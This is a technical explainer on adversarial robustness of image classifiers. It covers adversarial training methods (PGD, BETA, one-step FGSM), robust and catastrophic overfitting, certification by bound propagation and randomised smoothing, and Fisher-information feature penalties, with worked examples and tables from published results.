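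"Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game" claims that the usual approach, training on perturbations chosen to maximize cross-entropy, "voids all guarantees" on robustness. This is too strong, because if the exact maximum loss on an image is below log 2, no allowed perturbation can cause an error. The criticism does apply at the higher losses that real networks have on many images, where a cross-entropy attack can miss perturbations that cause errors, so the network isn't trained on them.

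Their remedy gives the attack and the weight update different objectives. For each wrong class j, the attack, called BETA ("best targeted attack"), maximises logit j minus the correct logit, then keeps the perturbation with the highest result. If the exact maximum is positive, the perturbation causes an error, and if it is negative, no perturbation within the budget can cause one. The weight update then lowers the ordinary cross-entropy at the chosen perturbation. With ten classes, BETA runs nine searches per image, and training takes considerably longer than with PGD.

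In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora also change only the attacker's objective. They flip the loss about the origin, so that the attack maximises a lower bound on the error. For two classes, the best perturbation stays the same because both losses depend only on the margin. But when the correct class leads by 10, the logistic loss has a slope of about 0.00005 and the flipped loss a slope of nearly 1, so the search no longer stalls on confident predictions. They prove that the attack converges for two-layer networks. Their proof for complete training runs also assumes that the data are linearly separable.

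BETA changes little as a test of existing networks. Robey and colleagues ran it on nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, and its estimates of robust accuracy were within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's at about a fifth of the running time. One component of AutoAttack that also targets wrong classes did equally well, so evaluators had already moved beyond plain cross-entropy, though most training recipes had not.

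### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting is a decline in robust accuracy on test images while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. Test robustness typically peaks just after the first learning-rate cut and then falls for the rest of the run. Robey and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with several methods and compared the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out data, with the last one. AutoPGD below is the self-adjusting form of PGD from AutoAttack.

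| Training method | Clean accuracy, best | Ten-step PGD, best → last | AutoPGD, best → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step FGSM | 81.96% | 42.64% → 1.49% | 41.56% → 0.00% |
| Ten-step PGD | 83.71% | 46.74% → 39.90% | 44.36% → 42.62% |
| Ten-step TRADES | 81.64% | 47.85% → 42.31% | 43.34% → 41.33% |
| Ten-step BETA | 85.37% | 45.67% → 45.39% | 44.32% → 44.12% |

BETA training loses almost no robustness between the two checkpoints, and Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of the cross-entropy attack. The table supports a narrower claim, because PGD and BETA training are equally robust under AutoPGD at their best checkpoints. Stopping PGD training in time therefore gives the same robustness with much less computation. BETA's clean accuracy at these checkpoints is higher by less than two points.

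A shortage of data probably contributes as well, given how much extra images helped Gowal and colleagues. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* reports that on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, adversarial training beats standard training when there are enough examples but gives a higher error under attack when there are few. Standard training still does well on clean images with that few examples. The attacks target the part of the image that identifies the class, and the paper proves a version of the result for linear classifiers.

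### The sudden collapse of one-step training

The first row of the table shows a different failure, called catastrophic overfitting. A network trained with a one-step attack can gain robustness normally for many epochs and then lose nearly all of it within a single epoch. Accuracy against the training attack stays high, so it does not reveal the failure.

Mądry and colleagues found that one-step training works for small budgets, where the loss is close enough to linear that one step gives nearly the same result as PGD. With a large budget, the attack produces such a restricted set of perturbations that the network overfits to them. Step size strongly affects Wong and colleagues' method, which fits this pattern. Practitioners can use the pattern to predict when training will collapse, but it doesn't explain why the collapse is so sudden or why training never recovers.

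Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied catastrophic overfitting by tracking the weights during training. In an ordinary FGSM run with a budget of 8/255, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan repeated the training with frequent checkpoints and tracked both the current weights and their running average. With the current weights, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the one-step FGSM attack and PGD was 0.82 before this drop and ended at 0.00. With the averaged weights, PGD accuracy stayed at 44–46% throughout.

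Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along the way, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while robust accuracy lost 69–77% of its value. On this account, the randomness of training makes the weights drift in this direction, and because the loss barely changes, training does not correct the drift. The loss may look flat partly because Pan's protocol smooths the labels heavily. This keeps the loss above roughly 1.4 even for perfect predictions, so a small percentage change can still be meaningful.

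The remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on validation images drops more than 8 points below its best value. Pan combined this with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the logits for clean and attacked images. The results below show accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are harder datasets, with 100 and 200 classes.

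| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from a random start (Wong and colleagues) | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| LIET, an earlier one-step method | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| One step with penalties and resets (Pan) | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

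Pan's method takes 1.05 hours per run, compared with about two for multi-step PGD. Most of its accuracy comes from the penalties, because the reset never fired on the two harder datasets and fired in only one of four CIFAR-10 runs. The reset makes training more reliable. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without it and none of the four with it did, though Pan calculates that this result is still compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The reset also has to happen early enough, since one run with a threshold of 10 points instead of 8 reset an epoch later and ended at 7.94% instead of 50.61%. The reset cannot rescue plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts there too.

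Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, explain the collapse by comparing it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern or "trigger" that someone plants in training data so that the network responds to the pattern instead of the image. In their account, one-step perturbations start to carry a pattern typical of the correct class, and the network learns to predict the label from the perturbation. This would explain why collapsed networks are often more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. To test this, they added a penalty that keeps perturbations for the same class from resembling each other, and it prevented the collapse across two datasets and two network types.

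They also found that collapsed networks contain a few weights far from their layer's average, and designed a penalty on these outliers. Their experiments use a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one, so their results are not comparable with Pan's. On CIFAR-10, the one-step method of Wong and colleagues ended at 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack without the penalty and 15.70% with it. A newer one-step method, which starts from perturbations accumulated in earlier epochs, went from 0.00% to 22.21%. An earlier technique that aligns clean and attacked predictions scored about the same, at 15.82% and 22.40% respectively. An epoch of training on clean images could also revive a collapsed network, but it tended to collapse again.

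The two accounts mostly describe different aspects of the same event. A network could drift along a flat direction and come to depend on triggers along the way, and a large single step would make both more likely. The accounts differ on the cause. If triggers make the training images easier, the change should lower the training loss, but Pan finds that the loss is not lower at the collapsed weights. Measuring the loss without label smoothing, in runs where triggers are known to appear, would help settle this. Both accounts give a practical reason to monitor training with a strong attack. During Pan's collapse, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% even as ten-step PGD broke the network.

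### The cost in clean accuracy and the current best results

Making a network more robust usually lowers its accuracy on clean images, and the loss grows with the strength of the training attack. When Robey and colleagues raised the number of BETA steps from 5 to 10 and then 20, clean accuracy at the best checkpoint fell from 87.02% to 85.37% and then 82.11%, while accuracy under AutoPGD rose from 41.44% to 44.32% and then 45.27%. The last ten steps added less than one point of robustness and reduced clean accuracy by more than three points. Conversely, Pan's collapsing network gained clean accuracy as its robustness disappeared.

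Bartoldson and colleagues' network leads RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and its clean accuracy is only about one point below that of the standard network on the same list. This gap understates the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, since the leading network is much larger and was trained on far more images. Bunzel's comparison of matched architectures found a larger average loss. The leading network's robust accuracy is 73.71%, so it still misclassifies more than a quarter of test images under attack, and results on this dataset remain far from the guarantee that an exact, near-zero maximum loss would provide.

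### Larger budgets and other norms

A robust network's accuracy can fall quickly when an attack falls outside the perturbation budget used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network at ε = 0.3 in ℓ∞, and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that value. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that adversarial training seems to work, at least when the network is tested against perturbations in the same norm used for training.

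The two standard perturbation budgets for CIFAR-10, 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, overlap only partly. An ℓ2 attack that concentrates its whole budget on one value changes it by about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit, so a perfect guarantee at 8/255 in ℓ∞ would cover all ℓ2 perturbations only up to a length of 0.031. An ℓ∞ perturbation that changes all 3,072 values in an image by the full limit has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

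Two linear classifiers show how far the norms can disagree. Both have a margin of 1 on some image. The first puts a weight of 10 on one pixel value and ignores the others, and the second puts a weight of 0.01 on each of the 3,072 values. Dividing the margin by the dual norm of the weights gives the smallest perturbation that can change the answer:

| Classifier | Smallest ℓ∞ perturbation | Smallest ℓ2 perturbation |
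|---|---|---|
| One weight of 10 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| 3,072 weights of 0.01 | 0.033 | 1.80 |

Both withstand the standard ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. ℓ∞ training would favour the first, which could withstand a larger ℓ∞ budget, but only the second withstands an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

Mądry and colleagues reported good ℓ2 robustness for their ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, with quite high accuracy even at a perturbation length of 4.5, but their inspection of the network gives reason to doubt this result. Its first layer had reduced to three copies of the image with a threshold applied, so pixel values well below the threshold have no effect. This is an excellent defence when no pixel can change by more than 0.3. An ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels across the threshold, but the gradient for a pixel below it is zero, so PGD cannot detect that a larger change would work. The measured ℓ2 accuracy is therefore an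 upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and probably a loose one.

### What a certificate requires

Certification needs a lower bound on the correct logit's lead across all inputs within the budget. Bound propagation obtains one by carrying ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose two inputs are 0.5 and 0.15 and each can move by 0.1. One hidden unit adds them and lies between 0.45 and 0.85. Another subtracts the second from the first and lies between 0.15 and 0.55. If the network's margin for the correct class is the first unit minus the second, the ranges give a lower bound of 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1, and certification fails. But the prediction is safe, because the margin equals twice the second input and so never drops below 0.1. The method misses this because it lets both units take their worst values at once, which no single input can produce. This looseness accumulates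 from layer to layer, and the bounds are often useless for networks that were not trained for certification. A trainer can instead minimise the loss computed from the bounds, which reduces an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD training reduces a lower bound. Training this way greatly reduces accuracy. The provably robust network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has less than half the clean accuracy of the top-ranked network, and its certified accuracy of 32.24% is less than half of the top-ranked network's accuracy under attack.

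Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier, built by running the network on many noisy copies of the input and taking the most common answer. Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, and let p be the probability that the network gives the winning class on a noisy copy. Moving the input by an ℓ2 distance r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and this can lower the winner's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) at worst, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The winner keeps more than half of the votes, and so the answer stays the same, for every r below

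R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.32, and covering the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5 requires p to be about 0.977. An average over random noise therefore gives a guarantee against the worst perturbation, and the proof applies to networks of any size or design. Each prediction requires many forward passes, and because p is estimated by sampling, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Sampling also limits the radius. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.95 at this noise level. The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, so covering it this way would take nearly twice as much noise, even if every copy still got the same answer, and more noise makes the images harder to classify.

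## What does a Fisher penalty on features measure, and how is it trained?

A Fisher penalty limits how precisely a network's features identify the input that produced them. The encoder adds noise to its features, whereas randomised smoothing adds noise to the input. Each input x therefore has a probability distribution over feature vectors instead of a single vector. If the distributions for an image and a slightly altered copy overlap almost completely, no later layer can reliably distinguish them.

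### Fisher information about the input

Fisher information measures how much information an observation gives about an unknown parameter. Suppose a thermometer shows the true temperature plus a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. One reading then has Fisher information 1/σ² about the temperature, which is 4 for σ = 0.5 and 0.25 for σ = 2. The same number measures sensitivity, because a small change in temperature is noticeable in the readings only if the errors are small.

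In a Fisher penalty, the input x takes the place of the temperature and the random feature vector T takes the place of the reading. Let p(t|x) be the density of the features given the input. The gradient ∇ₓ log p(T|x), called the score, is the rate at which the log-likelihood of the sampled features changes as x moves. The input Fisher information matrix is the average, over draws of T, of the score times its own transpose:

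F(x) = E[ ∇ₓ log p(T|x) · ∇ₓ log p(T|x)ᵀ ]

The matrix F(x) has one row and one column for each input coordinate. For a small perturbation δ, the KL divergence between the feature distributions at x and x + δ is approximately ½ δᵀF(x)δ. The trace of F(x), written Φ(T|X=x), is the mean squared length of the score. The trace sums the sensitivity over all input directions, whereas the largest eigenvalue measures only the most sensitive one. Pensia and colleagues average the trace over the data to obtain their penalty, Φ(T|X).

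The definition also applies to a classifier's output if we treat T as a class drawn at random from the softmax probabilities p. In terms of the Jacobian J of the logits, the matrix is then

F(x) = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, describe this matrix as the variance of the logits' gradients, weighted by the predicted probabilities. For a CIFAR-10 image it has 3,072 rows and columns, but its rank is at most ten, the number of classes. They can therefore find its largest eigenvalue from a ten-by-ten matrix without building the full one. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the same matrix.

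The better-known Fisher matrix in deep learning takes derivatives with respect to the network's weights instead. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), for example, uses it to study how a network stores memorised training images. High values of the two versions mean nearly opposite things. An appendix to *Fisher-Preserving Guidance* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, explains that high Fisher information about the weights means the data determine them well, so uncertainty is low, whereas high Fisher information about the input means small changes in what the robot's camera records can change its actions.

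In *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020) connect the Fisher information in a network's weights to the information its features carry about the input. An ordinary trained network computes its features without noise, so their Fisher information about the input would be infinite. They avoid this by imagining noise in the weights, with the most noise where the weight Fisher information is low and changes barely affect the loss. This makes the features noisy too, so their information about the input is finite. When the weights carry more information, less noise can be added to them without affecting the loss much, so the features carry more information about the input unless the encoder also becomes less sensitive.

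### The robust information bottleneck

Features that ignore the input have a Fisher information of zero, so the penalty needs a second term that rewards useful features. Pensia and colleagues take this term from the information bottleneck, a method that Tishby and colleagues introduced for compressing data while keeping what matters for a prediction. It uses the mutual information I(T;X), which measures how much knowing T reduces uncertainty about X. The ordinary bottleneck chooses the distribution of T given X to

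minimise I(T;X) − γ I(T;Y),

where Y is the label. Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, call I(T;Y) the relevance of the features and I(T;X) their complexity. The robust information bottleneck adds the Fisher term and moves the weight γ to the complexity:

minimise −I(T;Y) + γ I(T;X) + β Φ(T|X)

The added term is needed because compressed features can still be fragile. A yes-or-no feature that records whether one pixel exceeds a threshold carries at most one bit of information, but a tiny change to a pixel near the threshold can flip it. If we replace the sharp threshold with a sigmoid, Φ grows without limit as the sigmoid gets steeper, while the information stays below one bit. However, Pensia and colleagues prove that an upper limit on Φ(T|X) also limits I(T;X), so they can set γ to zero and still get compressed features.

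Their second version replaces the mutual information with squared error, which suits continuous labels better:

minimise mmse(Y|T) + β Φ(T|X)

Here mmse(Y|T) is the smallest mean squared error any predictor of Y can achieve from T. In both versions, β sets how much accuracy to give up for lower sensitivity.

### Linear and logistic features

For linear features with Gaussian noise, the penalty has a familiar form. Let T = Ax + ε, where the entries of ε are independent with variance 1. Up to a constant, log p(T|x) is −½‖T − Ax‖², so the score is Aᵀ(T − Ax) = Aᵀε. The average of εεᵀ is the identity matrix, which gives

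F(x) = AᵀA and Φ(T|X) = ‖A‖²_F.

The squared Frobenius norm ‖A‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries of A, so the Fisher penalty is ridge regularisation, also known as weight decay. Because the noise has a fixed size, smaller weights lower the signal-to-noise ratio.

Pensia and colleagues illustrate the effect with two classes centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Within each class, the first input has variance 2 and the second has variance 0.2. With a single feature T = w·x + ε, the penalty amounts to a cap on the length of w. Their formulas give the best w under each cap, and the table shows how well a classifier using the sign of w·x performs with that w.

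| Cap on ‖w‖ | Angle between w and the first axis | Clean accuracy | Distance from class centre to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84° | 99.0% | 1.09 |
| 1 | 68° | 97.4% | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 55° | 94.1% | 1.39 |
| Close to 0 | 45° | 91.1% | 1.41 |

Without a cap, the classifier relies almost entirely on the second input, which is less noisy. An attacker then only has to change that input. As the cap tightens, the noise ε outweighs the noise in the inputs, and the best w is the one that moves the class centres furthest apart. With this w, the classifier uses both inputs equally, which increases the distance an attacker has to cover but reduces clean accuracy by eight points.

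The logistic feature takes only the values +1 and −1, and its probability of being +1 is p = 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)). Its Fisher information is

Φ(T|X=x) = ‖w‖² p(1 − p).

Pensia and colleagues note that Wager and colleagues had found the same expression when approximating the effect of input noise on logistic regression, with p as the probability of the label rather than of a feature.

A raw Jacobian penalty on the same sigmoid gives a different value. The derivative of p with respect to x is p(1 − p)w, so its squared length is ‖w‖² p²(1 − p)², the form that *Contractive De-noising Auto-encoder* (2013) gives for sigmoid units. The Fisher value is this squared derivative divided by p(1 − p), which is the variance of a 0-or-1 variable with probability p. It therefore measures the change in the feature relative to the feature's own randomness. For the weights w = (3, −4):

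| w·x | p | Fisher information | Squared Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 6.25 | 1.56 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.001 |

Both penalties approach 0 as p approaches 0 or 1, so training can reduce them either by shrinking w or by making the feature more certain. For a point at distance 1 from the boundary, the Fisher information is 0.20 when ‖w‖ = 1, 0.42 when ‖w‖ = 2 and only 0.005 when ‖w‖ = 10. Larger weights can therefore lower the penalty if the training examples stay far enough from the boundary. Examples close to the boundary favor smaller weights, because their penalty grows with ‖w‖².

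### Rescaling the features or the input

Multiplying the features by ten also multiplies their noise by ten, so the Fisher information does not change. Pensia and colleagues prove the same for any smooth, invertible transformation of T. Such a transformation divides the density p(t|x) by the amount it stretches space around t. This amount does not depend on x, so it drops out when we differentiate the log-density with respect to x. The mutual information and mmse terms are also unchanged by these transformations, so the whole objective depends on the information in the features and not on how the network encodes it.

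A raw Jacobian penalty on features lacks this invariance. If a network halves its features h(x) and doubles the weights of the next linear layer, every prediction stays the same, but ‖∂h/∂x‖²_F falls to a quarter. Training can repeat this rescaling until the penalty is negligible, without making the network more robust. Having the encoder add noise of a fixed size prevents this, because smaller features are then harder to distinguish from the noise and the prediction loss rises.

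The Fisher penalty depends on the scale of the input. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) gives the rule that changing input coordinates multiplies the Fisher matrix on both sides by the Jacobian of the change. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, a one-unit change is 255 times smaller and Φ falls by a factor of 255², or 65,025. β must then be larger by the same factor for the penalty to have the same effect.

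Pensia and colleagues consider this dependence an advantage. If preprocessing shrinks the data along one direction, a perturbation of fixed size spans more of the data's range there, so the features should become less sensitive to changes in that direction. The ordinary bottleneck would extract the same features with or without the shrinking. Practitioners still have to choose the input scale deliberately, as they do with a perturbation budget.

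### Training with a Gaussian encoder

In a deep network, neither the mutual information nor the mmse term can be computed directly, so Pensia and colleagues minimise upper bounds. Their encoder has 2K outputs, which give a mean μⱼ(x) and a variance σⱼ²(x) for each of K features. Training on one example goes as follows:

1. Run the encoder to get the means and variances.
2. Draw standard Gaussian noise ε and set Tⱼ = μⱼ(x) + σⱼ(x)εⱼ.
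3. Predict the label from T and compute the cross-entropy or squared error.
4. Hold T fixed, differentiate log p(T|x) with respect to x, and square the length of the result.
5. Add β times this number to the prediction loss, differentiate the total with respect to the weights, and update them.

Step 2 uses the reparametrisation trick, writing T as a function of the noise so that the gradient of the prediction loss can pass through the random draw. In step 4, T has to stay fixed while x varies. If T moved with x, the distance between T and its mean would not change, and the means would drop out of the penalty.

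For this encoder, the score in step 4 is

∇ₓ log p(T|x) = Σⱼ [ εⱼ ∇μⱼ + (εⱼ² − 1) ∇σⱼ ] / σⱼ.

Averaging its squared length over the noise gives an exact formula:

Φ(T|X=x) = Σⱼ ( ‖∇μⱼ‖² + 2‖∇σⱼ‖² ) / σⱼ²

Computing this formula directly takes a separate input gradient for each of the 2K outputs, or 20 gradients for ten features. The sampled version needs only one, but its estimate is noisier. Pensia and colleagues used a single sample in their MNIST experiments. To predict, they averaged the outputs over 12 draws of the features.

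Step 5 takes the most computation because it differentiates an expression that already contains a derivative. Pensia and colleagues warn that this may take a lot of computation for large inputs. Bartoldson and colleagues measure the computation in adversarial training by counting forward passes. By the same measure, the encoder's forward pass counts as one, the input gradient as another, and differentiating both with respect to the weights as about four more. The total is about six, twice that of a standard training step, while seven-step PGD takes the equivalent of 17. The input-gradient pass also has to stay in memory until the weight update.

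If training keeps the complexity term γ I(T;X), the usual bound is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution p(t|x) and a standard Gaussian. This bound penalises features far from that Gaussian, so it fixes their scale and loses the invariance of the exact objective. Pensia and colleagues worried that omitting the term might let the weights grow without limit, but saw no notable harm in practice.

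### The solution for Gaussian data

When X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the best features are linear with Gaussian noise, and the squared-error version has an exact solution if every input has the same variance σₓ² and the inputs are uncorrelated. Let Σ be the matrix of covariances between the inputs and the labels. The eigenvectors uᵢ of ΣΣᵀ are the input directions that matter for prediction, and each eigenvalue λᵢ measures how strongly its direction varies with the labels. Pensia and colleagues show that the best features are

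Tᵢ = (√dᵢ / σₓ) uᵢ·X + εᵢ, with dᵢ = √(λᵢ/β) − 1 if λᵢ ≥ β and dᵢ = 0 otherwise.

The signal in Tᵢ has variance dᵢ and the noise has variance 1, so dᵢ is the feature's signal-to-noise ratio. A higher β reduces every ratio and removes a direction completely once β reaches λᵢ. With σₓ = 1 and eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 0.25, for example, the inputs can explain at most 5.25 units of the labels' variance:

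| β | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ | Fisher information | Label variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 9 | 4 | 1.5 | 14.5 | 4.55 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising β from 0.04 to 0.25 removes almost three quarters of the Fisher information but less than a quarter of the explained variance, because the weak directions add sensitivity but contribute little to prediction. At β = 4 the features are pure noise, which makes them perfectly robust but useless for prediction.

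Zaidi and colleagues describe how the ordinary bottleneck also has a Gaussian solution, in which directions appear or disappear at critical values of the trade-off weight. With a single label and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, both methods choose the same direction. When inputs are correlated or have unequal variances, Pensia and colleagues have no closed form for the squared-error version and minimise an upper bound instead.

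### Related penalties

Several other methods limit sensitivity to the input. They differ in which derivative they penalise and in whether they compute it or estimate it using noise.

| Penalty | Quantity to keep small |
|---|---|
| Fisher | Trace of F(x) for noisy features |
| Contractive | ‖∂h/∂x‖²_F for features h without noise |
| Noise-matching | Average of ‖h(x + ξ) − h(x)‖² over random noise ξ |
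| Gradient-norm | ‖∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y)‖² |
| Layer-wise Jacobian | Squared Jacobian norm of each layer, averaged over layers |
| Spectral | Squared largest singular value of each hidden layer's weights |

If the encoder's noise is Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation σ, the Fisher penalty equals the contractive penalty on the means, divided by σ². The two penalties differ by more than this constant factor only when the network learns its own variances or when the noise is not Gaussian, as with the logistic feature.

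Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, developed the contractive penalty for autoencoders, networks that encode an input and then reconstruct it from the code. The reconstruction loss prevents the features from collapsing to a constant, as the labels do in the robust bottleneck. It keeps the features sensitive along directions in which the training data vary, while the penalty reduces their sensitivity along other directions, whether or not those directions help with classification. Rifai and colleagues also make the decoder reuse the encoder's weights, which prevents the network from shrinking its features and enlarging them again in the decoder.

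Noise-matching penalties approximate the same quantity without an input gradient. For small noise, h(x + ξ) − h(x) is close to Jξ, where J is now the Jacobian of the features. If each entry of ξ has variance σ², the average squared length of Jξ is σ²‖J‖²_F. In *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, Alain and Bengio (2012) prove a similar result for denoising autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct a clean input from a noisy copy. With small Gaussian noise, the training loss is the ordinary reconstruction error plus σ² times the squared norm of the Jacobian of the whole reconstruction.

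That penalty covers the encoder and decoder together, so part of the reduction can come from the decoder. Rifai and colleagues prefer to penalise only the encoder, because it is the only part they keep for classification. According to *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (2014), adding the noise to the inputs of the hidden units instead of to the image also produces the contractive penalty. By the count used above, noise matching on features takes about as much compute as six forward passes, the same as the Fisher penalty, but needs no second derivatives.

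The gradient-norm penalty uses the squared norm of the loss's input gradient for the correct label only. Averaging this quantity over labels drawn from the network's predictions would give exactly the trace of the output Fisher matrix, because the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y. It does not penalize feature sensitivity when the effects on the loss cancel out.

*DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) penalises each layer separately. For a layer with weight rows Wᵢ and inputs zᵢ to its activation function φ, the penalty is Σᵢ φ′(zᵢ)²‖Wᵢ‖², which is then averaged over the layers. This is the contractive penalty applied to one layer at a time, and it needs only a few lines of code and no input gradient. It does not measure the sensitivity of the whole network, which depends on the product of the layers' Jacobians. For example, two one-unit linear layers with weights 4 and 0.25 leave the size of a perturbation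 unchanged, as do two layers with weights of 1, but the average penalty is about 8 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

Martnishn compared DREG with four other regularisers and with no regulariser in 960 training runs of small networks. Average test accuracy was 76.70% with DREG, 76.36% with a gradient-norm penalty and 76.27% with no regulariser. DREG's differences from dropout and spectral normalisation were not statistically significant. Some runs used noisy labels or noisy signals, but none used adversarial attacks, so the results provide little evidence about worst-case robustness.

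Spectral penalties limit each layer's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction instead of the sum over all directions. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, start from a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The bound divides the length of the feature vector by the largest feature Jacobian norm nearby, so rescaling the features does not change it. Their penalty omits the feature length and replaces the Jacobian norm with the singular values of the hidden layers' weights, which take less computation. They acknowledge that a later layer can undo a global rescaling of the features.

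The penalty leaves out the last layer because users of a pretrained encoder usually train a new one. Leaving it out also helped when the whole network was trained at once. On a two-dimensional toy task, penalising all layers mostly shrank the last layer and did not control the features, while leaving out the last layer increased the distance to the boundary. On MNIST, penalising only the hidden layer also gave larger adversarial distances and a smaller loss of accuracy than penalising both layers.

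Two other methods have similar names but act on the network's output instead of its features. Shen (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue*, aims to reduce the largest eigenvalue of the output Fisher matrix by adding the matrix's trace, an upper bound on that eigenvalue, to the loss. Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, penalise a geometric distance between the output distributions for a clean and a perturbed input. This requires a perturbed input for each example, so the method is closer to TRADES than to a derivative penalty.

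## How are the worst-case and average-case objectives related mathematically?

For small perturbations, the worst-case and average-case objectives depend on the same matrix, the input Fisher information matrix F. Under an ℓ2 budget, the worst perturbation changes the output distribution in proportion to the largest eigenvalue of F, while random noise changes it on average in proportion to the trace. The gap between the two therefore depends on how many large eigenvalues F has, and a classifier's F can have only a few.

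### The quadratic approximation

The derivation starts from the KL divergence between the output distributions at x and x + δ and expands log p(y|x + δ) in powers of δ. The first-order term contains the average of ∇ₓ log p(y|x) over the network's own predictions, which equals the gradient of the sum of all class probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the term is zero. The second-order term gives the approximation from the previous section:

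KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

For the logistic feature from the previous section, with w = (3, −4), w·x = 2.2 and a trace of F of 2.25, a step of length 0.1 along w gives an approximate divergence of 0.0112. The exact value is 0.0128 for a step towards the decision boundary and 0.0098 for a step away from it. The approximation is the same for δ and −δ, so an attack that uses it has to check both signs.

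Now let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of F and let aᵢ be the component of δ along the i-th eigenvector. Then δᵀFδ = Σ λᵢaᵢ². An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε does best to put the whole length into the first component. Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every coordinate gives each aᵢ² an average of σ². So

worst case: ½ε²λ_max

average under noise: ½σ² tr F.

Terzi and colleagues derive both expressions for the features of a network, and Zhang and colleagues prove the expansion for its output.

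### Trace and largest eigenvalue

With K classes, F equals Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, where J is the Jacobian of the logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the matrix in the middle has rank at most K − 1, and so does F. Its trace is the sum of at most K − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, none of them negative, which gives

λ_max ≤ tr F ≤ (K − 1) λ_max.

Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a typical length of σ√d, so it matches an attack of length ε when σ² = ε²/d. Suppose F has two non-zero eigenvalues, 4 and 1, for a CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072, and ε = 0.1.

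| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perturbation of length ε | ½ε²λ_max | 0.020 |
| Average under noise of the same typical length | ½(ε²/d) tr F | 0.000008 |
| Trace penalty with weight ½ε² | ½ε² tr F | 0.025 |

In general, the worst case is dλ_max / tr F times the noise average. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this factor lies between 3,072/9, or about 341, and 3,072. The trace penalty in the last row contains the same trace as the noise average but does not divide it by d. With ten classes, the penalty is between one and nine times the worst case. Shen and colleagues penalise the trace because it gives an upper bound on the worst case. With two classes, F has a single non-zero eigenvalue, so the trace penalty equals the worst case.

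A trainer can freely increase the weight of a penalty, but noise needs a larger variance to have the same effect. To match an ℓ2 attack of length 0.5, the noise would have to have a standard deviation between 0.17 and 0.5 for each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise of that size visibly degrades the image, and the quadratic approximation may no longer hold.

The same calculation explains the MNIST result of Szegedy and colleagues, in which noise nearly twice as large as the adversarial distortion caused no errors. MNIST has 784 inputs and ten classes, so noise of the same length as the distortion should have an effect 87 to 784 times smaller, and making the noise 1.7 times as long only triples its effect.

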